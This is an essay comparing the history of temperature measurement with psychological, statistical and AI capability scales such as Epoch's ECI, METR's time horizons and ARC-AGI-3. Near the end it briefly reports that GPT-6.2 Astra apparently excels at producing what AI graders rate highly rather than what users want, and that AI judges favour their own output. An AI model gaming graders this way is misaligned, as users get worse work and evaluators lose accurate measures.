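In *History of 'temperature'*, John McCaskey (2020) traces the word and its relatives from medieval times, when "temperature" meant a mixture of qualities, especially contrary ones such as hot and cold. In the 1750s the *Pennsylvania Gazette* would report that the liquor in a thermometer had risen thirty degrees, but not that the temperature had. By the 1780s it gave temperatures in degrees. McCaskey finds that the invention of the thermometer had little effect on the concept. Fahrenheit's reliable instrument mattered much more, and so did Thomson's effort to make the degree a unit of measure.

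He also objects that Chang uses "thermoscope" sometimes for an instrument without numbers and sometimes for one whose numbers only put temperatures in order. McCaskey argues that if Chang had kept to the second meaning, every instrument before Thomson's absolute scale would count as a thermoscope. This seems too strict, since it would put Regnault's air thermometers in the same class as Galileo's tube of water. But it does show that thermometers had numbers before they had equal degrees.

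Chang writes of a time before people could say with confidence what thermometers measured. McCaskey replies that "there was never such a time", because people said without hesitation that thermometers measured temperature, even if they understood the word differently. Even without a thermometer, people could distinguish how hot a thing was from how hot it felt. Prehistoric kiln operators judged heat by test pieces and the colour of heated clay, and cooks watched for butter to melt.

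The physicist Travis Norsen, in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* (2010), thinks the instruments mattered much more than that. He argues that the concept of temperature came from using early thermometers in cases where they seemed to conflict with touch. Moving air feels cooler than still air, but in 1710 an experimenter left a bellows beside a thermometer for some hours, then used it to blow air at the thermometer, and the reading did not change. A block of metal left outside on a winter night feels colder than a block of wood at the same temperature. Norsen concludes that touch was never wrong, because it responds to several things at once, including the material, the movement of the air and the warmth of the hand, and the thermometer isolated one of them. He therefore rejects Chang's description of instruments as correcting sensation. But people did use touch to judge how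 hot things were, and those judgements needed correcting even if the sensations weren't wrong.

Sherry and McCaskey are easier to reconcile. Black could build an argument on the gap between 120 and 125 degrees only because he had thermometers that people could trust to within a degree or two. He also needed a little theory, since he had to assume that the heat one body loses goes into another, but he didn't have to assume that heat is a fluid or a kind of motion. So measurement came before theory in the sense that people had reliable numbers long before they knew what temperature is, but they needed at least a little theory of heat to defend the claim that degrees were equal.

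### Psychologists look to thermometry

Psychologists face a similar question about attributes such as depression and mathematical ability. Researchers routinely average questionnaire scores to find out whether a drug works, which assumes that a point represents about the same amount at either end of the scale. One approach, measurement theory, sets out formal conditions that comparisons must meet before an attribute can be treated as a quantity. Temperature did not become a quantity by passing such a test, and Sherry proposes its history as a better guide. He doesn't promise that psychologists will succeed, and leaves them to decide whether comparing their accomplishments with Black's is encouraging or discouraging.

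Others have been more hopeful. Larroulet Philippi mentions a popular textbook of psychological testing that refers worried readers to Sherry's article. He also discusses Laura Bringmann and Markus Eronen's 2016 paper *Heating up the Measurement Debate*, which uses Chang's history to advise psychologists. He reads them as accepting that current scales are not quantitative but expecting some later ones to be. On this view, psychologists should, like the thermometer makers, propose that an attribute is a quantity, develop theories and instruments together, and see whether the results become more consistent. In *Sensory Measurements*, Barwich and Chang make a similar case for measuring sensations, and say that epistemic iteration deals with the difficulties there as it does in physics.

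These authors took a procedure and a reason for patience from thermometry. This helps answer the claim that psychology has failed because its first scales were crude. But a procedure that worked for temperature may not work for depression, and so far psychologists have few laws like Black's, in which differences on a scale predict something else.

### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists took on the instrumental task of finding ways to put numbers on attributes, but not the scientific task of showing that those attributes are quantities (Michell, 1997). In *Is psychometrics pathological science* (2008), he adds that he knows of no research programme dedicated to testing whether psychological attributes are quantitative. He argues that it doesn't follow that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity just because temperature, which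 people first knew only as more or less hot, proved to be one.

Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, describes how an attribute can have an order without being a quantity. Ice, liquid water and steam differ in kind, but a ten-degree rise in ice is the same sort of thing as a ten-degree rise in steam, so we can ask which of two rises in temperature is larger. Mathematics problems of increasing difficulty may not allow this comparison. The second of three problems might need a technique that the first doesn't, and the third might need a different kind of insight. Somebody who can solve all three is better at mathematics than somebody who can solve only two, but Michell sees no sense in asking whether the step from the first problem to the second is as big as the step from the second to the third. On this view, a better instrument would not help, because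 there are no distances to measure.

Medieval followers of Aristotle made a similar objection to temperature, pointing out that heats, unlike lengths, do not add up. Larroulet Philippi notes that this version has not survived, since nobody now doubts that temperature is a quantity. Michell's version is harder to dismiss because it concerns differences between degrees, not addition.

One of Larroulet Philippi's two good replies uses Michell's own example, a scale of how well elderly people can look after themselves, with items such as climbing stairs and bathing. Michell treats this independence as just the set of things a person can do. Suppose one woman can climb stairs but not bathe, and her neighbour can bathe but not climb stairs. Neither woman's set of abilities includes the other's, so neither is more independent, and they are not equal either. Michell wanted to show that such attributes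 have an order without distances, but by his definition they often lack even an order.

The other reply is that many psychologists see ability as an underlying attribute that causes people to solve problems, much as temperature causes mercury to expand, rather than as a list of solved problems. The problems can then vary widely. This answers Michell's argument, but psychologists must then explain how the attribute produces the scores, in enough detail that the explanation could turn out to be wrong. Larroulet Philippi thinks few have tried. Similarly, *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* uses the history of thermometry to argue that psychology has progressed slowly partly because psychologists neglect the law connecting what they observe to what they want to measure.

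### Earthquakes and reading tests

Larroulet Philippi suggests that psychologists would learn more from seismology than from thermometry. Experimenters could heat and cool a flask of water as often as they liked, but seismologists have to wait for earthquakes, which are complicated, varied and mostly inaccessible. Early scales of earthquake size combined effects as different as general panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground, much as a depression scale combines symptoms.

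In 1935 the seismologist Charles Richter based an earthquake magnitude scale on one effect, the largest swing recorded by a particular type of seismometer. He corrected for distance and used only earthquakes and instruments in Southern California, so that the rock and the depth of the earthquakes would be roughly similar. The scale could fail if stations in different places assigned different magnitudes to the same earthquake, or if the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes changed with distance. When Richter and his colleague Beno Gutenberg tried to extend the scale beyond California, they and others learned more about the factors he had set aside, which exposed faults in the magnitude scales and led to better ones.

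The closest parallel in psychology may be the Lexile programme, which measures reading ability. Its researchers specify a text's difficulty in advance from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. They can then check whether easy and hard texts yield the same estimate of a student's ability, and whether the ratio between two students' odds of answering correctly stays constant across texts. For example, if one student answers 80 per cent of questions on an easy text correctly and another answers 67 per cent, their odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, a ratio of 2. If the first student's score falls to 50 per cent on a harder text, or odds of 1 to 1, the second's should fall to 33 per cent, or odds of 1 to 2.

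Larroulet Philippi does not claim that Lexile has made reading ability a quantity. Passing this test would not prove that it has, because, as Michell points out, statistical models of this kind could also fit an attribute that has only an order. Similarly, the agreement among Regnault's air thermometers showed that they all followed one law, but not how to space the degrees. Still, a reading scale that can fail a test has an advantage over a questionnaire whose scores people simply add up.

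### An absolute scale of evidence

In *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018), Veronica Vieland takes Thomson's absolute temperature as a model for statistics. Scientists use several statistics to judge how strongly data support a hypothesis. The most common is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis under test, such as that a drug has no effect, were true. A small p-value counts as strong evidence against that hypothesis.

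Vieland asks what kind of scale the p-value is. Most people would find a change from 0.05 to 0.04 less exciting than one from 0.04 to 0.001, so they seem to be comparing differences. But scientists also freely replace p with its logarithm. The second change is about four times as large as the first on the original scale, and more than sixteen times as large on the logarithmic one. Vieland calls a scale whose unit changes size in this way a "rubber scale".

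Evidence statistics are in some ways worse than early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different numbers for the same bath, but they normally agreed about which of two baths was hotter. Vieland notes that different evidence statistics can rank the same studies in different orders, and can even disagree about which of two hypotheses the data support.

Their zeros are also a problem. Suppose someone tests whether a coin is fair and gets heads on exactly half the tosses. The p-value is 1 and its logarithm is 0 whether there were two tosses or a hundred, even though an even split in a hundred tosses is much better evidence that the coin is fair.

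Another of Vieland's examples compares two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads a quarter of the time and that it does so three quarters of the time. If half the tosses are heads, the data are equally probable under both, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is 0. It would also be 0 if the only data were rolls of an unrelated die. Yet the tosses are evidence against both hypotheses, and that evidence grows stronger as they accumulate. After 20 tosses, the result is about 18 times less probable under either hypothesis than it would be with a fair coin. After 100 tosses, it is nearly two million times less probable. A logarithm of 0 can therefore mean either that there is no relevant evidence or that there is strong evidence against both hypotheses.

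Vieland considers the zero of the Kelvin scale special because physicists had to discover it, with the help of a theory of heat. She wants a scale of evidence whose zero has a similar basis and whose unit means the same for every kind of data. Her examples show that the familiar statistics do not provide such a scale. Researchers could also use these examples to test any replacement, but the examples alone do not determine its unit.

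Thomson's history suggests that fixing a scale of evidence would be difficult even with a good theory. Vieland calls Thomson's first absolute temperature scale a rubber scale because its degrees do not match Celsius degrees. But theory gave no reason to prefer either of Thomson's two scales, and he and Joule chose the second largely because it nearly matched the air thermometer. Statisticians have no agreed scale of evidence that a new one could be chosen to match.

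## What anchors an AI capability scale?

Thermometer makers needed fixed points, equal degrees and, to measure beyond one instrument's range, a second instrument whose range overlapped the first's. Three current scales of AI capability meet these needs in different ways. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes humans. In a 2026 *Nature* paper on general scales for AI evaluation, Lexin Zhou and colleagues rate how much each question demands of whoever answers it.

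### Two models in place of ice and steam

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the ECI:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) is one half, a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 per cent on it.

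Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model at 150, C − D is 4.6. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, and σ(0.97) is 0.72, so the model should score 72 per cent. On WeirdML it should score 59 per cent. The calculation also works backwards. A model that scores a fraction s has a capability of

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α,

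so 72 per cent on ARC-AGI points to a capability of about 150.

This assumes that we already know D and α, but Epoch has only the scores. It has to find the C, D and α that together fit the scores best, and the scores don't determine the zero or the unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, fixed both by giving an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale. Epoch now anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. In November 2026 it put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models top the index. If the anchors were the freezing and boiling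 points of water, both models would be at 220 °C.

The numbers 130 and 150 cannot be wrong, because Epoch stipulates them, as Celsius did his. But a fixed point also has to be the same thing each time. Anyone could melt more ice and use an unmarked tube of alcohol to check that its temperature was the same. GPT-5 is one company's product, and its scores depend on its settings and on its harness, the software and instructions through which a tester runs it. An earlier table from Epoch AI lists the anchor as "GPT-5 (high)", the version set to reason at length. "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" refers to two releases, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts at 1.81 and 1.97. One unit on that paper's scale equals about 24 of Epoch's current points if the earlier release is the anchor, and about 29 if the later one is.

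The anchors can also move relative to the other models. Epoch AI warns that adding data may slightly shift the values of models whose own scores have not changed, and that it may revisit the calibration points. The two anchors have no uncertainty by definition, so the interval Epoch gives for any other model describes its position relative to them. If the estimated gap between the anchors is wrong, every other gap on the scale is wrong in proportion, as happened when a thermometer maker marked the boiling point in the wrong place.

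*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Epoch's estimates hardly changed when the data were refitted with other benchmarks as the anchor. Dropping benchmarks at random left the rate of progress of the best models at about 0.54 old units a year, usually between 0.43 and 0.64. But the choice of benchmarks still matters for reasons unrelated to capability. For example, a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice.

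### The curve sets the intervals

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on using a logistic curve to relate benchmark scores to capability. On ARC-AGI, going from 50 to 60 per cent takes 1.9 ECI points by the formula, while going from 85 to 95 per cent takes 5.8. If scores were assumed to rise in a straight line with capability, the two improvements would count as equal. Choosing a curve is like the thermometer maker's decision to divide his tube into equal parts because he took mercury to expand evenly.

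*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent. On scores left out of the fitting, the line explained 86.8 per cent of the variation and the logistic curve explained 86.4 per cent. These results therefore give no reason to prefer the logistic curve, which sets the size of the steps on the capability scale.

Even if the logistic curve fitted perfectly, it would not show that ECI points are equal steps of capability. Suppose that somebody replaces C with a number K, which is 1 at an ECI of 130 and doubles every 10 points, so that 140 becomes 2, 150 becomes 4 and 160 becomes 8. The formula turns into

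score = 1/(1 + (K₀/K)ⁿ),

where K₀ is the benchmark's difficulty on the new scale and n is its slope multiplied by 10/ln 2. It predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But the step from 150 to 160 is now four times as large as the step from 130 to 140. No benchmark result could show which scale has the equal steps. Thomson's two absolute scales of temperature were related in the same way.

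We can use the scores to test a weaker claim, that the benchmarks all follow one pattern, much as Regnault's air thermometers did. If the formula is right, then on every benchmark, steep or shallow, the gap in ln(s/(1 − s)) between models at 140 and 145 should equal the gap between models at 145 and 150. A benchmark on which the lower gap was reliably twice the upper one would be evidence against the formula. Passing this test would show that the benchmarks share a pattern, but not how the scale should be spaced.

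### Hours of human work

METR measures the difficulty of a task by timing people who do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and relies mostly on experts' estimates.

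Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula as

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the model should succeed on 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of twelve-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

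This is the ECI's formula with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But Epoch infers how hard a benchmark is from how AI models do on it, while METR gets a task's difficulty from how long it takes people. METR therefore has some independent information about f, the law that links what it observes to what it wants to measure.

A horizon still averages over very uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

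On METR's scale, equal steps are equal ratios of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the time by ten. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether such steps are also equal in difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he let the relation between human time and difficulty bend where the data required it. The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This objection is stronger than the one about the ECI's curve, because if half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, spacing the scale differently won't change that. Water in a thermometer tube has a similar flat stretch just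 above freezing, where its volume barely changes with temperature.

### Whose hours?

An hour is well defined, but the time a person needs for a task depends on the person. METR's contractors start each task without background, as a new employee would. METR thinks that someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, and says that top engineers would be too. It also says that using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25 per cent.

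Even within METR's pool, people vary widely in how long they take on a task. By METR's own analysis, 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

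The choice of people matters less for the rate of progress. If METR had hired people who were twice as fast at every task, every horizon would be half as long. A rise from 1 hour to 8 would become a rise from half an hour to 4, which is still three doublings. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10 per cent. But the rate is unaffected only if short and long tasks are off by the same factor. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

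Human working time can also drift as tools improve. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to another benchmark, using human times estimated by language models, with no true times to check them against. Its estimates are for a median AI researcher working without AI, whereas METR let people use language models on some of its research tasks. People with such help finish sooner, so the tasks count as shorter and a model's horizon is lower. If METR timed its tasks again every few years with the tools professionals then used, a model's horizon could fall by hours even though the model hadn't changed. Keeping the old times avoids this, but then the unit is an hour of work by someone with the tools of a particular year.

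The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. The horizon it reports for a model covers software and research tasks with clear, automatically checkable goals.

### Levels of demand and the world population

Zhou and colleagues' scales, known as ADeLe, cover 18 demands, including attention, quantitative reasoning and various kinds of knowledge. Each scale has a written rubric describing levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model reads a question and the rubrics, then assigns the question a level on every scale without seeing how AI models answered it. A question might get 4 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for attention. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) say in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that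 the resulting profiles of levels help explain what a benchmark measures and predict how a model will do on new questions. For example, a model that usually fails at level 3 in quantitative reasoning will probably fail a new question at level 4.

The rubrics work like a fixed point, since anyone can apply the same text to a new question. They are also meant to make the levels equal steps. As a rule of thumb, each level should cut the share of the world's population who could answer correctly by the same factor, B. If p is that share, the level in Romero and colleagues' version is

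L = −log_B(p).

If B = 10, as assumed in the original scales, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3.

Romero and colleagues set out to check this assumption. They cite Chang's *Inventing Temperature* for the view that people constructed temperature scales from familiar reference points, and they see no reason in principle why cognitive capabilities should be different. They also object to scales that compare AI models only with one another, because the population of models changes fast. That objection applies to the ECI, whose anchors are two models.

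Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues had results from sources including school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. For each question, they told a language model who had taken the test and how many had answered correctly, and asked it to estimate the success rate for the whole world. To check whether language models can make such adjustments, they gave them the results of one group, such as the younger participants, and had them predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were off by an average of only 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the groups' unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while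 the unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. The adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on TIMSS, whose participants were more like the world population because they came from many countries.

The estimated values of B varied widely. B was about 32 for volume, which concerns how much material a question involves, about 17 for attention, and 5.1 for knowledge. It was close to 1 for comprehension and for spatial reasoning, so questions at higher levels were hardly more difficult for people. On the scale for understanding other minds, questions at higher levels appeared easier, probably because there were few difficult examples. A model at level 3 in both volume and comprehension has therefore not reached the same point relative to people on the two scales, and Romero and colleagues propose recalibrating the scales to correct for this.

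They argue that using humanity as the standard is not circular, because one could also measure people's feet in units of the average human foot. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that someone has measured the average foot. Here language models both assign the levels and estimate the success rates, so if they misjudge what people find difficult, the same mistake could affect both and look like good calibration. The top levels are especially hard to check. With B = 10, level 5 is a question that one person in 100,000 can answer, and even a test with several thousand participants would probably not include anyone who could.

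### When a model solves nearly everything

A thermometer can't measure higher temperatures once its liquid reaches the top of the tube. METR's task suite came close to a similar limit in February 2026, when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

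No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of any task METR had tested. Few of the tasks were too long for the model, so METR had little evidence of where the model's success rate would drop. The result therefore depended heavily on the assumed curve and on details of the data, as METR showed by changing its analysis.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
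|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 h 59 min |
| The same, but with every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes successful | about 9 h |
| Only tasks that METR has never published | 7 h 11 min |
| Usual method, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |

The second row is the strangest because crediting the model with tasks it failed lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can allow for those failures only by sloping gently everywhere, which makes it cross 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Better performance on five-minute tasks should not lower the estimate of what a model can do in a day, so this is a fault in the method. It mattered little while the suite had plenty of tasks that no model could do.

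METR tried several other curves, and the reasonable ones gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. That is much less than the uncertainty from having so few long tasks. In May 2026 METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

In METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Longer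 tasks raise the top of the scale but weaken the human anchor, because the lengths of very long tasks tend to be estimated rather than timed.

Cotra suspects that the concept of a time horizon may stop making sense for tasks that take many weeks. In METR's sense, a test of a hundred sums is a hundred separate thirty-second tasks rather than one fifty-minute task. Many software projects that would take one person months may similarly be collections of shorter tasks that a team could share out. A model that could reliably do two weeks' work might then be able to make progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would jump from weeks to years without much change in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would take, rather than one person. METR also points out that a three-year horizon could mean working for three years with the usual feedback from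 a manager, or with none. METR's tasks could not distinguish these because none involved repeated exchanges with a person.

### Joining new tests to old ones

Epoch extends the top of its scale by adding harder benchmarks, which it links to the old ones through models that have been tested on both. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 80 per cent on the old benchmark has a capability of 143.9. If it scores 20 per cent on the new one, the new benchmark must have a difficulty of 157.7. A later model that gets everything right on the old benchmark and 60 per cent on the new one then has a capability of 161.8.

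The join is only as accurate as the scores in the overlap. If a better harness had raised the first model's score on the new benchmark from 20 to 25 per cent, the estimates of the new benchmark's difficulty and the later model's capability would both be about 3 points lower. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so Epoch needs several models in the overlap, and the errors in their scores partly cancel. It now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near 0 or 100 per cent give little information about a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The newest benchmarks had the weakest connections. Hardly any model did well on them, and the paper reports that it probably overestimated their difficulty as a result.

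METR can add a task without any such chain, because the time humans need for it puts it directly on the scale. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. If human time were a perfect measure of difficulty, this should have made the estimates more precise without moving them in any particular direction. But the horizon of GPT-4 fell, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation. Two sets of tasks with the same human times can differ in difficulty for AI, much as two mercury thermometers with the same fixed points could differ because of their glass.

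Another way to avoid running out of difficult tests is to compare models directly. Chess-style ratings compare each model with other models, whereas the ECI uses benchmarks. Since the other models improve too, no model can reach full marks. The website LMArena ranks AI models this way, using people's votes for the better of two answers. Such ratings give only the distances between models, so they need an anchor as much as the ECI does. They also depend on voters being able to tell which answer is better.

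Models could also write the tests. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI for its researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

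## Do AI capability scales agree with one another?

Regnault could judge thermometers without knowing the true temperature because he only checked whether thermometers of the same type gave the same reading in the same bath. Nobody knows an AI model's true capability either, but anyone can measure the same model twice and compare the results.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its makers, ARC Prize, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. They score a model partly by how many actions it needs compared with the median person who finished the same level.

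ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
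|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model's best scores on the same benchmark differ by 37 points between the two harnesses. The harness also changes how reasoning seems to affect scores. On the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points, and a model that doesn't reason at all scores twice as high as one that reasons a little. On the other harness, effort hardly matters, partly because scores can't go above 100 per cent.

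If ARC-AGI-3 followed the ECI's formula with the original ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, changing the harness at maximum effort would be equivalent to a difference of about 18 ECI points. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

The next version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same split. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's scores of 100 per cent with the adapted harness and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. The previous version's best score was 7.6 points lower on one harness and 0.1 points lower on the other.

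OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9 per cent. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because the adapted harness mostly stops the model from losing its own earlier reasoning. Still, comparing the 99.9 per cent with another company's score from the Standard harness would be misleading.

ARC Prize says that the Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. It now publishes both scores with labels. This is a sensible solution, similar to Regnault's when he found that he had to say which gas was in his thermometer, but it means that each score belongs to a model and a harness together. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own code. Because the human players had no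 such tools, ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A score can also depend on who marks the answers. Hong found that AI models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a benchmark judged by a model could rank the same answers differently from one judged by people. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

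The ECI averages over many benchmarks, which should reduce such effects, but its score for a single model still changes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166. The two-point change is within the uncertainty, since Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for models at this level extend about three points either way, but it is as large as the earlier gap between the two models.

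### Why correlation is too weak a test

A correlation between the scores on two capability scales doesn't show that the scales agree. For example, the readings of the mercury and water thermometers in the same five baths correlate at about 0.96, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line. Yet when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads 26.

Almost any two scales that rise together will correlate strongly, even if they space their degrees differently. Gregory Lewis, a critic of capability scales, replaced each model's ECI score with its rank, which discards the size of the gaps between models. The ranks still correlated with the original scores at about 0.97. So if another scale correlates with the ECI at 0.97, this may only mean that the two put models in nearly the same order.

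A stricter test compares gaps. If two scales both have equal steps, a gap twice as large as another on one scale must also be twice as large on the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The mercury thermometer rises 50 degrees in each half of its range, while the water thermometer rises 26 degrees over the first half and 74 over the second, so at least one of them must have unequal degrees.

### A straight line and an exponential

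By this test, the ECI and METR's time horizon disagree badly. The best ECI score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, while time horizons grow exponentially, with a long-run doubling time that METR estimated at six or seven months.

Lewis compares two consecutive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measure capability, that 426-minute increase was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about thirty times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the ECI, Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 and Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, a gap only about a fifth as large as the one between the first GPT-4, at 126.2, and Opus 4.5.

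Counting doublings instead of minutes removes most of the conflict. Lewis considers the two charts essentially the same except for their vertical axes. He also finds that the number of doublings follows a much simpler measure, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each doubling corresponds to about 6 percentage points.

He suggests that the exponential growth may come from people rather than AI. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs by the same factor, a model that improves steadily will have a horizon that grows exponentially. Psychologists have found that the times people take on tests vary by ratios in roughly this way. METR's own engineers were also about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's code, though few people would call them ten times as capable.

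This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make doublings the correct unit. Employers pay for work by the hour, so someone interested in economic value might have good reason to measure in hours. Converting hours to economic value is still uncertain, because METR says that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work that can be automated. A model that needs half as much help may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

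The ECI and time horizons don't match closely, even when time horizons are counted in doublings. If each doubling corresponded to a fixed number of ECI points, growth on both scales would speed up by the same percentage at the same time. Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 90 per cent on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40 per cent on time horizons in October 2024. It called the two results consistent, and both do show acceleration, but by those figures each doubling came with about a third more ECI points after both changes than before them.

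Two models can also score about the same on one scale and far apart on the other. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are within 0.03 of a point on the ECI, but on METR's earlier set of tasks their horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes. The gap in horizons may be only measurement error, since METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Regnault could reject mercury because his readings were precise enough to make a difference of 6.5 degrees meaningful, but METR's measurements are often too imprecise for the equivalent test.

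### Level on the index, apart at work

Most people who look at a capability scale want to know what models can do outside the tests. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. One way to check is to give models real work and see whether the results match their scores.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and marked them by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent each.

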